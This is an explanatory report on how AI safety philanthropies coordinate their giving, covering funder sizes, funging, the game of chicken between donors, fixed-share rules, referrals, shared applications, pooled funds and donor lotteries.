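# How AI Safety Funders Coordinate Their Giving

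## Who funds AI safety and why their decisions interact

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and training that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Companies and governments fund part of it, and private donors fund much of the rest. Their donations have grown quickly. *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026), a guide from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, puts donations to the field at around $9 million in 2017. In 2025, one organisation, Coefficient Giving, gave over $400 million.

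This money reaches researchers through about a dozen foundations, pooled funds and advisers to wealthy people, and many of them support the same groups. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters. When FAR.AI next asks for money, each of them has to guess what the others will do.

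### The funders and their size

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, first published in summer 2026, is a public list of these funders. It includes Manifund itself, a platform for public grant proposals. The figures below come from the November 1, 2026 edition and cover only AI safety, even for organisations that work on several causes. A dash means the bulletin has no figure.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
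|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz; Open Philanthropy until November 2025 | $409M | 232 | $1B | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | 0 | $250M | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with some funds of its own | $60M | – | $200M | 18 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit | $30M | – | $100M | 11 |
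| Astralis Foundation | Pooled money from over a dozen donors, for work in Asia and Europe | – | – | $100M | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Grant rounds paid for by Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35M | 88 | $64M | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | Platform on which several funders give together, opened in 2026 | $0 | 0 | $45M | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent grants | about $15M | – | $40M | 1 |
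| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | 27 | $20M | 2 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that makes fast grants | $0 | 0 | $11M | 1 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | – | – | about $10M | 2 |
| Manifund | Platform for public proposals | $6M | 144 | $8M | 2 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | 20 | $4M | 1 |

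Coefficient accounts for 72% of the 2025 column's total of about $570 million and 54% of the 2026 column's total of about $1.85 billion.

Both sums are rough. Some money appears in two rows, for instance when Coefficient gives to BlueDot or when the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes a grant through Manifund, although the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* does not expect this to change the overall picture. Several entries are the bulletin's own estimates. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is based on a statement in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants, and by November it had not published a list of them. The figures for BlueDot and Manifund are extrapolated from the year's giving so far. Such estimates can change a lot between editions. For Longview, the summer edition doubled the half-year rise in a running total on Longview's website, which gives about $350 million for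 2026, while the November edition uses a target of $200 million from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down.

The largest funders' own totals are firmer. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reports totals of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, with 2026 on track to exceed $1 billion. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its 2025 total is lower than the bulletin's because it covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, while the bulletin adds up the public grants of two whole funds. The amounts in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) add up to $34.33 million. For its main 2026 round, SFF recommended $63.13 million, of which Tallinn pays $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million.

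Moskovitz is a source of money for three of the funders in the table (Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons), so AI safety has fewer independent sources of money than it has funders.

### Counterfactual impact, funging and room for more funding

A grant's counterfactual impact is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it, including what other funders would have done. A $200,000 grant changes very little for a research group that could have raised the same amount elsewhere within a week, however good its research turns out to be. The grant instead leaves another funder with $200,000 still to spend.

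Grantmakers call this displacement "funging", from "fungibility". GiveWell, which evaluates charities mostly in global health, uses the term in *Revisiting leverage* (2018) for spending that crowds out money from other sources. If Longview gives a laboratory $500,000 and Coefficient responds by cutting its own planned grant to the laboratory by the same amount, Longview has in effect paid for whatever Coefficient funds next.

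An organisation's room for more funding is how much money it could use well, on top of the income it expects. A group that could use $3 million well next year and expects to raise $2 million has room for $1 million more.

Accounting for what other funders would otherwise have done can considerably change how a project is judged. In a hypothetical example from GiveWell, a charity and a government each spend $5,000 on a programme that saves 1,000 lives. Counting all the money equally, each life costs $10 to save. But the government would otherwise have saved 250 lives with its share, so the charity's $5,000 saves a net 750 lives, at about $6.67 each. The charity's spending is more cost-effective on this count because it draws in money that would have done less good elsewhere. Adjusting for funging usually makes a funder's spending look less cost-effective.

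Funders can't know for certain what another funder would have done, so they have to estimate a probability. GiveWell (2024) described settling on a best guess, such as a 20% chance that someone else would have paid, and publishing a range around it. If a grant does 10 units of good and the other funder's next choice would do 4, a 20% chance that the other funder would have paid for the grant gives it an expected impact of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. At 80%, the expected impact falls to 5.2. AI safety grantmakers seldom make this calculation. According to 80,000 Hours, they rely mostly on personal heuristics, gut feeling, talks with peers and the results of similar grants.

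Room for more funding is also hard to judge from outside. In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, appealed for more staff in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). A reader who had evaluated applications for SFF replied that five well-known organisations could each absorb another $10 million, and asked why such gaps existed if Coefficient had money waiting. Muehlhauser gave four possible reasons:

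- the organisation wants a wider mix of funders, and money from outside Coefficient is scarcer
- the extra work would be useful but falls below Coefficient's bar
- the room appeared only after Coefficient's last grant
- the renewal is in a queue that staff have not reached

An SFF evaluator who sees only the gap cannot tell these cases apart, and they call for different decisions. If the renewal is in the queue, SFF's grant may replace money that Coefficient would have paid some months later, so its main effect is to provide the funding sooner. If the work is below Coefficient's bar, SFF's grant does not replace any Coefficient money, but a well-informed funder has already considered the work and preferred something else.

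### What goes wrong without coordination

The most visible problem is repeated work. The research organisation Forethought reported in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) that both Longview and Coefficient had evaluated and endorsed it. A second opinion is worth having, particularly if the second evaluator has not seen the first one's verdict. A third or fourth takes as much time and adds less, and evaluators have little time. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, described an SFF round with over 200 applications, for which each evaluator was supposed to set aside 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application if spread evenly. Mowshowitz consistently spent more than 30 hours and still felt short of time.

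Funders may also all overlook the same project. Oliver Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, pointed out that many of the most effective grants are small and that information about applicants is scattered across the internet. 80,000 Hours sensibly warns grantmakers that others may have passed over a proposal for good reasons, but a funder who gives an earlier rejection too much weight will repeat any mistake behind it. Deferring too much to earlier rejections is one source of correlated blind spots, which are good projects or hidden flaws that several funders miss for the same reason.

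Two funders who want the same project to go ahead may also each wait, preferring that the other pay. EA Forum's *Philanthropic coordination*, an entry on a discussion site for people interested in effective charity, describes how the project can then get nothing, because each donor gives to a second choice and trusts the other to cover the project they both like best. Donors can also overfund a charity by accident. If two donors each pick at random between two equally good charities, half the time they pick the same one, which then has more than it can use while the other has nothing.

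Charities of all kinds have long complained about waiting for funders to decide. Nonprofit AF's *Foundations, stop playing the reckless game of Funding-Chicken* (2020) argues that the wait most hurts groups with the least time and money to keep going in the meantime. In AI safety, a delay can end a project. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI laboratory to found an organisation. Both had other job offers, and Brewer thought a slower funder would probably have lost them.

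### The waiting problem as a game

Suppose funders A and B have $1 million each. Project X needs $1 million and is worth 10 points to each funder. Money beyond the first million adds nothing to X. Project Y is worth 6 points to A and 2 to B, and Project Z is worth 2 to A and 6 to B. The table gives A's points first and B's second.

| | B pays for X | B pays for Z |
|---|---|---|
| A pays for X | 10, 10 | 12, 16 |
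| A pays for Y | 16, 12 | 8, 8 |

If A funds X and B funds Z, A gets 10 from X and 2 from Z, for a total of 12, and B gets 10 from X and 6 from Z, for a total of 16. If each funds its own project and neither funds X, each gets 6 + 2 = 8.

If A is sure that B will fund Z, A does better to fund X, which gives it 12 points instead of 8. If A is sure that B will fund X, A does better to fund Y, which gives it 16 instead of 10. The same is true for B, so each would fund X if the other wouldn't, but is 4 points better off if the other does. Game theorists call this structure "chicken". It differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does.

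So each funder has a reason to seem unwilling to pay for X. If A can convince B that it will never fund X, B's best response is to fund X itself. To convince B, A might announce a grant to Y early or keep quiet about how much it likes X. When both funders try this, they end up with 8 points each, the worst result in the table.

The risk is considerable even if neither funder is bluffing. Suppose the two cannot talk, and each funds X with probability p. In equilibrium, A must expect the same payoff from either choice, so 10p + 12(1 − p) = 16p + 8(1 − p), which gives p = 0.4. Neither funds X 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and both fund it 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). Each funder's expected payoff is 11.2 points.

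Now suppose they agree to put $500,000 each into X and the rest into their own projects. If half the money buys half the value in Y and Z, each funder gets 10 + 3 + 1 = 14 points. The total is 28 points, the same as when one funder pays for X alone, but splitting the cost removes the penalty for being the only one to pay, and so the reason to hold back.

The agreement still needs something to keep the funders from breaking it. Suppose X cannot start on half its budget, and A breaks the deal by giving everything to Y. If B still gives only its half share, X fails and A gets only 7 points. But B would rather fund all of X, which earns B 12 points, than let X fail and fund Z, which earns B 8. If A expects B to rescue X, A can expect 16 points from breaking the deal. A promise to pay half is safe only if it lapses when the other half does not arrive, or if the funders expect to deal with each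 other again and care about their reputations.

This depends on A and B disagreeing about what comes after X. If Y were worth 6 to both of them, neither would mind who paid for X. Michelle Hutchinson made a similar point in a comment on GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014), saying that donors with similar values could pool what they know and choose the next-best charity together. AI safety funders differ on second choices. Tallinn's priorities include legal limits on AI development, such as speed limits and off-switches. Macroscopic's include the welfare of AI systems, and Astralis looks for neglected work in Asia and Europe.

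### When one funder is much larger

A and B have equal budgets, but Coefficient expects to give more in 2026 than all the other funders in the table combined. GiveWell faced a similar imbalance in 2014, when Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, planned to give GiveWell's recommended charities slightly more than all individual donors combined. Good Ventures chose to announce its grants before the main giving season rather than wait until the end of the year and top up each charity to an exact target. If it had waited, a small donor's gift to one charity would have moved Good Ventures' money to another, and small donors would also have had reason to wait.

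In a harder case the same year, a donor told GiveWell in confidence that they planned to give $1 million to a deworming charity, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative. GiveWell thought the charity could use $6.3 million at most, and the donor thought $8.3 million. If GiveWell had counted the gift towards its own target, the charity would have ended up with $6.3 million and the donor would have added nothing. If the donor had kept quiet and given last, the charity would have received $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target at $6.8 million, halfway between those two totals. The donor still lost half the effect of the gift by disclosing the plan, but hiding it would have denied GiveWell's other donors the use of that information.

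In GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali* (2016), the economist considered whether a large funder should fill gaps last or pay a fixed share. Ali expected donors to be slow to notice that a large funder was cancelling out their gifts. Once they noticed, he expected them to give less or give to weaker charities. A fixed share avoids this but can leave good charities short. The notes also describe a compromise, in which the large funder pays half of a gap, waits, and then fills half of what remains. If the gap is $10 million and small donors give $2 million, the large funder pays $5 million and later $1.5 million, leaving the charity $1.5 million short. Each extra dollar from a small donor still raises the charity's total by 50 cents.

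### New money and few grantmakers

Much more money may be coming. 80,000 Hours cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could together give $37–100 billion a year, to all causes, once Anthropic and OpenAI are public. By comparison, 80,000 Hours puts all philanthropic spending on AI safety up to mid-2026 at under $5 billion. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Muehlhauser wrote that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance, in grants and investments, over the next several years.

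Coefficient Giving is planning for many new donors but does not know how much money will arrive or when. In the summer the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time.

People who can judge AI safety projects are scarcer than money. Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work. If the $1.85 billion expected for 2026 passed through 60 people, each would have to place about $31 million that year. Longview had six AI grantmakers at the start of 2026, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, and Coefficient says its main constraint is staff time. One reader of Muehlhauser's appeal questioned whether there was a shortage, estimating that the field already had one grantmaker for every 28 people working in it. A Coefficient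 grantmaker replied that it is better to count the people who could work in the field if someone funded them, since much of the job is now finding founders for organisations that do not yet exist.

New donors will mostly be busy people with no background in grantmaking. In Austin Chen's *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka argued that such donors rarely find a stranger they would trust with most of their wealth, so they fall back on people they already know. Others give through established grantmakers. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, the organization directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, across all its causes, more than twice as much as the year before. Donors who rely on a grantmaker avoid repeating its work but share its mistakes, while those who set up alone join the funders waiting to see whether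 others will give first.

That game gets harder with more players. Suppose the values are the same as in the example, but n funders each choose, without talking, between paying for X and funding a project of their own. In equilibrium, X goes unfunded with probability 0.6 raised to the power n/(n − 1). That is 36% with two funders, 46% with three and 57% with ten, because each has more reason to think that somebody else will pay. Real funders do talk, but the number of pairs who would need to talk grows faster than the number of funders. The thirteen funders in the bulletin's table make 78 pairs, and thirty would make 435.

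## Referrals, shared applications and pooled funds

Two funders who know each other can agree in one conversation on who will pay for a project, but a large funder cannot do that with many small donors. GiveWell faced this problem in 2014 and 2015, while advising Good Ventures, and wrote publicly about the options and its reasons for choosing between them.

### What share the largest donor should pay

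GiveWell called it the "giver's dilemma" when two donors each wait for the other to pay. Its ideal solution was for them to be honest about their plans and pay half each. Good Ventures could not negotiate with every individual who supported GiveWell's recommended charities, so it needed a rule it could follow alone. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compares several such rules. The table applies them to a hypothetical charity that can use $10 million and receives $2 million from individuals.

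| Rule for Good Ventures | Good Ventures pays | Charity's total | Added by one more dollar from an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the whole gap first | $10M | $12M | Nothing it can use |
| Fill what is left at the end | $8M | $10M | $0 |
| Match individuals dollar for dollar | $2M | $4M | $2 |
| Pay a fixed half | $5M | $7M | $1 |

Good work would have been funded soonest if Good Ventures had filled the charities' whole funding gaps first. But GiveWell would then have stopped recommending those charities to individuals, and it expected individuals to give them tens of millions of dollars that year and perhaps far more in future. If Good Ventures had waited until February, after the December donations, it could have closed every gap with less of its own money. But as in 2014, this would have cancelled out individuals' gifts, because Good Ventures would have given less whenever they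 gave more. GiveWell did not want to give advice that appealed only to people who misunderstood this. Matching would have made individuals' gifts count for more, but it would also have let individuals determine how much Good Ventures gave and to which charities.

GiveWell chose the fixed share, with an exception for the most valuable gaps. It wanted Good Ventures to pay 100% of these, which came to $24.9 million, because filling them mattered more than other donors' incentives. The share was 50% for other gaps that beat GiveWell's benchmark of giving cash directly to very poor people. GiveWell then recommended whichever was larger, the $24.9 million or half of all the gaps that beat the benchmark and suited individual donors. Half was about $44.4 million, so those gaps must have totalled about $89 million. Good Ventures was to spend the $44.4 million on the gaps in order of priority, leaving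 the less urgent ones to individuals.

GiveWell chose half because it wanted a figure that did not depend on its forecast of individual giving. Adjusting the share to the forecast would have been another way of filling whatever individuals left unfunded. *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* objects that Good Ventures was so much larger than the other donors that its fair share was probably above 80%. On gaps of $89 million, an 80% share would have left individuals to give about $18 million instead of $44 million. The objection is strong if a fair share depends on ability to pay today, but weaker if individual giving was about to grow as much as GiveWell hoped.

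A second objection, made in *Annual splitting of funding gaps can be...* (2016), is that a fixed share stops protecting small donors when a charity's gap carries over from one year to the next. Suppose Good Ventures pays half of a charity's gap every year, and any money the charity fails to raise would be just as useful a year later. If an individual gives an extra $1 million, next year's gap is $1 million smaller, so Good Ventures pays $500,000 less. The year after, it pays $250,000 less. Its savings eventually approach the full $1 million, so the individual's gift only gets the money to the charity sooner. This matters less when an opportunity would disappear without timely funding, for example when a researcher would otherwise take another job.

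GiveWell used the formula for one year, which is too short to show how individuals would have responded to it. Holden Karnofsky (2016), then head of the Open Philanthropy Project, described what replaced it in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*. He still favoured splitting as the default in hard cases and did not want a reputation for filling every gap. But he based that year's recommendation of $50 million for GiveWell's charities on other grounds, mainly a guess that saved money might do more good later and a reluctance to cut support abruptly. He also regretted spending so much of the year's thinking on coordination and so little on the value of saving.

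### Dividing work by size, speed and recipient

Funders can avoid some of these dilemmas by supporting different kinds of projects. The table compares four AI safety funders, using Manifund's November 2026 bulletin. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which closed in August 2026, shares a row with its successor. A dash means no figure is publicly available.

| Fund | Grant size | Time to decide | How projects reach it |
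|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $12,000 to $160M | Up to 3 months for open calls | Mostly its own research, some open calls |
| LTFF, now the Transformative AI Fund | Typically $10,000 to $150,000 | 6–8 weeks, currently longer | Open application at any time |
| Longview Philanthropy | – | – | Its own research, occasional calls |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | – | Aims to be fast | No open application |

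The funders differ most clearly in grant size. Coefficient's 232 grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million. The LTFF made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, totalling just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) explains that the LTFF's successor expects to make few grants above $300,000 and none above about $1 million, because larger funders already serve established organisations well. Those larger funders can rarely assess small requests or reply within weeks. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* similarly argues that Coefficient's grants were usually in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and that people who needed less had few funders to apply to besides the LTFF.

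The Tactical Opportunities Fund specialises in making grants quickly. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* describes a fund pooled from several donors that has raised over $30 million and committed to more than 150 grants. It can decide quickly because it has about one member of staff, but it has no open application, so it depends on its manager's contacts to hear about projects.

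Longview also looks for urgent opportunities. Its private pool supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. Longview directs most of its money, however, by recommending grants for wealthy donors to make. Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* describes a two-stage investigation, after which at least two staff members must consider a grant exceptional. Donors then receive a written report that includes the strongest argument against the grant.

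Legal rules also limit which projects each funder can support. The LTFF belonged to a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism. *Closing the LTFF* (2026) reports that some of the fund's most promising grants, including those to individuals, companies and projects close to policy, took disproportionate time and created legal risk for the charity. SFF can recommend a grant to an individual only if an existing charity, called a fiscal sponsor, receives the money on their behalf. It can also support companies only from certain countries. Longview's donors give through foundations, donor-advised funds and other vehicles, so Longview should have some choice about who pays for a legally awkward project.

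Specialised funders still need to ask what other funders will do. Longview's investigators ask early on what would happen if they did not recommend a grant. The same question applies to gifts to Longview's own funds. Giving What We Can (2023), which advises people on where to donate, evaluated Longview's public fund and expected that donations to it would partly free up other money that Longview directs. It still allocated half of one of its own funds to Longview's fund because it thought well of Longview's other grants too.

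### Referrals between funders

A funder that rejects a project, or can pay for only part of it, may know of another that would be interested. When Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy, its *Request for proposals: AI governance* told applicants that other philanthropists wanted to hear about grants it recommended, and asked for permission to share the application with them. Each of those philanthropists gave far less than Open Philanthropy, usually to a narrow range of projects, so applicants could not count on a referral leading to money. A fund manager said in *Long Term Future Fund: Ask Us Anything* that the LTFF sometimes forwarded applications with the applicant's permission but had no systematic programme for doing so.

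Coefficient went further in September 2026, when it handed its whole career grants programme to BlueDot Impact, along with a grant to support it. Coefficient now sends those applicants to BlueDot, whose career grants take 12 days on average. BlueDot in turn offers recipients of its seed grants, worth $20,000 to $200,000, introductions to Coefficient and Longview, so an applicant can start with a fund that handles small requests and move to a larger one.

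Some information passes between funders through people who work with several of them. JueYan Zhang runs the Tactical Opportunities Fund and, according to Schmidt Sciences' profile *JueYan Zhang*, also approves speculation grants for SFF. Manifund lists Zhang as an adviser to Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. Someone who works with all three can spot a duplicated grant without any formal procedure, but applicants cannot tell which of their proposals that person has seen.

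Under its written terms, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) may show an application to anyone it enlists as an evaluator, and to other funders who might want to support the work or assess it afterwards. It needs the applicant's permission to share the material any further, and the form asks about this. SFF does not advise applicants on where else to apply, and it gives no feedback to those it turns down (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026), so they can't tell the next funder why SFF rejected them.

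### One application for many funders

A common application lets an applicant write one proposal for several funders. In 2023 the non-profit Nonlinear set up a network that sent applications to many donors at once, and people argued about whether this was wise. In *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)*, Caleb Parikh, then head of EA Funds, doubted that many good projects were going without money, and thought that existing funders saw much of what they passed over as harmful or of little value. Kat Woods of Nonlinear replied that the most common case was a project that had received some funding but not enough. Parikh's worry applies less to such a project, since at least one funder has already judged it worth supporting.

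The newer platform grantmaking.ai makes projects public instead of circulating them privately. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a shared database where experienced reviewers publish their top choices with reasons and others can comment. It is mainly for donors with $100,000 to $10 million or more who lack contacts in the field. According to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, the approach should help most with small grants, which existing funders neglect. The first round, which closed in July 2026, funded 33 of 581 applications. Reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 projects had a favourable public review but no grant from the round, and other donors could look them up.

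Lightcone Commons also imports applications from grantmaking.ai, Manifund and the LTFF. When the LTFF closed, it passed on almost all the live applications it had permission to share, so those applicants did not have to start again.

### SFF's list of further opportunities

After its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) published a list of the grants its process would have recommended with a bigger budget. The list gives other donors the results of SFF's evaluation without requiring them to read any applications. SFF had produced a similar list in 2024, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

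The list depends on two sets of marginal value functions, which are curves showing how valuable each additional dollar would be. Each of the twelve recommenders drew one for every application they evaluated. Jaan Tallinn, the funder, drew one for each recommender to show how much money to allocate on that person's advice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) explains how SFF reran the calculation with an extra $5 million and with an extra $15 million.

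Tallinn's curves covered the first $5 million, so SFF could use them as they stood. It had to extrapolate for the remaining $10 million. It divided this money among the recommenders in proportions taken from Tallinn's existing curves, then used each recommender's own curves to find the next grants. If the proportions gave one recommender 20%, SFF would use that person's curves to allocate $2 million. The amounts for $15 million are less certain because Tallinn never stated a view on spending that much.

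SFF listed only amounts of at least $100,000 or at least 10% of what the organisation had asked for. Three entries show how the results differ:

| Organisation | With $5M more | With $15M more | Share of the last $10M |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio (biosecurity) | $780,000 | $950,000 | $170,000 |
| METR (tests of AI models) | $220,000 | $1,210,000 | $990,000 |
| AI Futures Project (forecasting) | $20,000 | $220,000 | $200,000 |

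The amounts in the second column include those in the first, so METR would receive $1.21 million in total. SecureBio would get most of its money from the first $5 million, which suggests that the recommenders thought its next $780,000 was more urgent than most alternatives but saw less need after that. METR would get far more from the last $10 million than from the first $5 million. A donor with $500,000 to give would do better to look at the first column, and one with several million might consider both.

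The published amounts total about $4.9 million and $14.2 million, so the list covers nearly all of the simulated money. The list does not update as donors give. If two donors each gave METR the full $1.21 million without telling each other, METR would receive twice what the simulation recommended. SFF asks donors to write in after giving a significant amount, which lets it learn what the list achieved but does not stop two donors from making the same gift in the same week.

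### Pooling money in the AI Safety Fund

Donors who pool their money let one body choose grants for all of them. The AI Safety Fund is unusual because both AI companies and philanthropists paid into it. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists the fund's start date as October 2023 and its size as over $10 million. The Forum is an industry body whose founding members, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all contributed to the fund. So did Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation.

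The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran the fund at first. The initial grants went to researchers the fund had approached directly, for work on testing the capabilities and risks of advanced models, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (2024). In late 2024 the fund held open calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, which drew over 100 proposals. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (December 2025) names 11 recipients, who received more than $5 million in total.

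In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing. The Forum took over the fund directly and plans to use the remaining money for narrow research projects on urgent problems. By November 2026 the fund had named no recipients for that year, and Manifund thought the fund was winding down.

The change of manager matters because much of the fund's purpose is independent testing of AI models. Meridian was an outside organisation that separated the companies from the researchers examining their products, but now the companies' own association manages the money. There is no public evidence that this has influenced any grant, but an arrangement like this should have a successor manager chosen before it needs one.

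Pooling also did not stop the contributors from funding the same groups separately. FAR.AI, whose main supporters include Schmidt Sciences and SFF, was among the 11 recipients, so money from Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences reached it both through the pool and through separate grants. This may be sensible if the grants cover different projects, but someone has to check that they do.

Larger pools have followed, including the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which has over £27 million from backers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund. The project has not published how much each backer gave, so outsiders cannot tell whether they contributed equally or one provided most of the money.

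### When a rejection becomes known

Sharing applications is less risky than sharing verdicts. An unfunded project that reaches a new donor may be unexamined, or several funders may have examined it and rejected it for good reason. The second case is a problem economists call adverse selection. An LTFF grantmaker collected examples in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*. In one, another funder had already rejected the applicant. When the LTFF asked why, that funder described serious doubts about the project leader's competence in a sensitive field, which the LTFF would not have learned from the application.

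The same grantmaker gave several reasons for not publishing rejections. Some rejections rest on private information about the applicant, and writing them up takes time. People might also stop applying if every other funder could see that they had been rejected. And funders who see each other's decisions may simply copy them.

A funder that copies another's decision can mislead a third. Suppose half of all projects are good, and each funder judges a project correctly 70% of the time. Funder A rejects a project, and Funder B defers to A and rejects it too without looking closely. Funder C likes the project but counts two independent rejections against it, and so puts the chance that it is good at 30%. The right figure is 50%, because only A and C have judged the project, and their opinions cancel out.

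C could avoid the mistake by asking B how it reached its decision. If a funder rejected an application because the applicant is an individual or the project is too small, other funders should not count that against the application. SFF's terms also help, because another funder can receive the application without SFF's evaluation and form its own view first.

The more harm a bad grant can do, the more checking is worthwhile. In a reply, Manifund compared AI safety grants to early investments in start-ups, where one great success pays for many failures. In its example, one project in 100 is worth 1,000 points, four do 100 points of harm each, and the rest do nothing, so funding all 100 gains 600 points. If instead two are worth 1,000 points each and three do 1,000 points of harm each, funding everything loses 1,000. Manifund thought the first case was closer to reality. Another commenter pointed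 out that a start-up investor can lose only the money invested, while a bad safety grant might fund someone who is careless with dangerous information. Manifund's view seems reasonable for most research grants, but for projects in sensitive fields, calling the previous funder seems worth the small effort.

### Leaving a project to another fund

Donors can also be wrong about which projects a fund will support. Several donors told an LTFF manager that they had funded projects because they were confident the LTFF would fund them and they could provide the money a few weeks sooner. The manager checked and found that the LTFF had already rejected some of these projects and would probably have rejected others.

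Turning a project away because it falls within another fund's specialty is a mistake unless that fund is active. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made 100 to 200 grants a year up to 2024, worth $5–6 million annually, but its public database lists only 20 for 2025, worth $1.2 million. Any large funder that still left small requests to the LTFF that year left many of them without a funder. BlueDot has since taken on much of this work. By November 2026 it had made more than 1,200 grants worth about $9 million, nearly all of them in 2026.

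## Donor lotteries

In a donor lottery, small donors pool their money, and a random draw picks one of them to decide where all of it goes. Each donor's chance of winning is proportional to their contribution. Only the winner has to spend time comparing projects, and the winner has enough money to make that time worthwhile. Donors who give to a pooled fund instead leave the choice of grants to the fund's managers.

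### How the draw works

Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery* gives the rules of the main public lottery, which held its last draw in January 2025:

1. The organiser announces a pool of fixed size, such as $100,000. A guarantor, who may be a wealthy donor, promises to cover any shortfall.
2. Donors contribute before a closing date. They can claim the same tax relief as on other donations, whether or not they win.
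3. Each donor receives a range of numbers in proportion to their contribution. The guarantor holds any numbers left over.
4. At a time announced in advance, the organiser takes a random number from a public source run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, so anyone can check the result.
5. The donor holding that number recommends grants. The charity that holds the money has the final say and can pay only for work that fits its legal purposes.

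Suppose Alice puts $20,000 into a $100,000 pool, Bob $10,000 and Carol $30,000. Their chances of winning are 20%, 10% and 30%, and the guarantor has the remaining 40%. If Alice wins, she directs the full $100,000, of which the guarantor supplies $40,000. If the guarantor wins, it gains control of the $60,000 that the others gave. The guarantor has a 60% chance of paying $40,000 and a 40% chance of gaining $60,000. Its expected loss and expected gain are both $24,000, so it breaks even on average, but it must have the $40,000 ready.

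When contributions exceed the pool, the organiser opens a second pool of the same size. If Dave now adds $50,000, $40,000 of it fills the first pool and $10,000 goes into the second, where the guarantor holds the other 90%. A single random number decides both pools. Dave's winning ranges in the two pools do not overlap, so Dave still has a 50% chance of directing $100,000.

Because the pool is fixed, a donor's chance of winning and the size of the prize do not depend on who else enters. Even without a guarantor, entrants do not subsidise each other's favourite charities on average. If ten friends each put in $10,000, each has a 90% chance of losing control of their $10,000 and a 10% chance of gaining control of the others' $90,000, so the expected loss and the expected gain are both $9,000. A donor might still avoid a pool without a guarantor if another entrant would fund something harmful,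 since winning would let that entrant do so on a larger scale.

### What an entrant gains

A donor who contributes $10,000 to a $100,000 pool has a 10% chance of directing all of it, so the expected amount they direct is still $10,000. Any gain has to come from using the money better.

Suppose research takes $5,000 worth of time and raises the value of a gift by 20%, whatever the gift's size. A donor who researches a $10,000 gift alone gains $2,000 of value for $5,000 of time. In the lottery, the donor does the research only after winning. The expected gain is 10% of ($20,000 − $5,000), or $1,500, so entering is worth as much as giving $11,500 directly without research. With these figures, research is worth doing for any pool above $25,000.

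The calculation assumes that entering takes no effort and that the winner does the research. It also assumes roughly constant returns, meaning each dollar does about as much good in a $100,000 gift as in a $10,000 one. If the average dollar did 12.5% less good at the larger size, the gain would disappear. A winner can guard against this by splitting the money among several projects.

Larger gifts can also do more good per dollar, since $100,000 may pay for a new employee and $10,000 will not. Carl Shulman, the researcher who came up with donor lotteries, suggested that small donors use them to reach between $50,000 and $500,000. He thought multimillion-dollar pools risked missing good small projects, although they might suit someone who wanted to start a new organisation.

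### From the first lottery to the last

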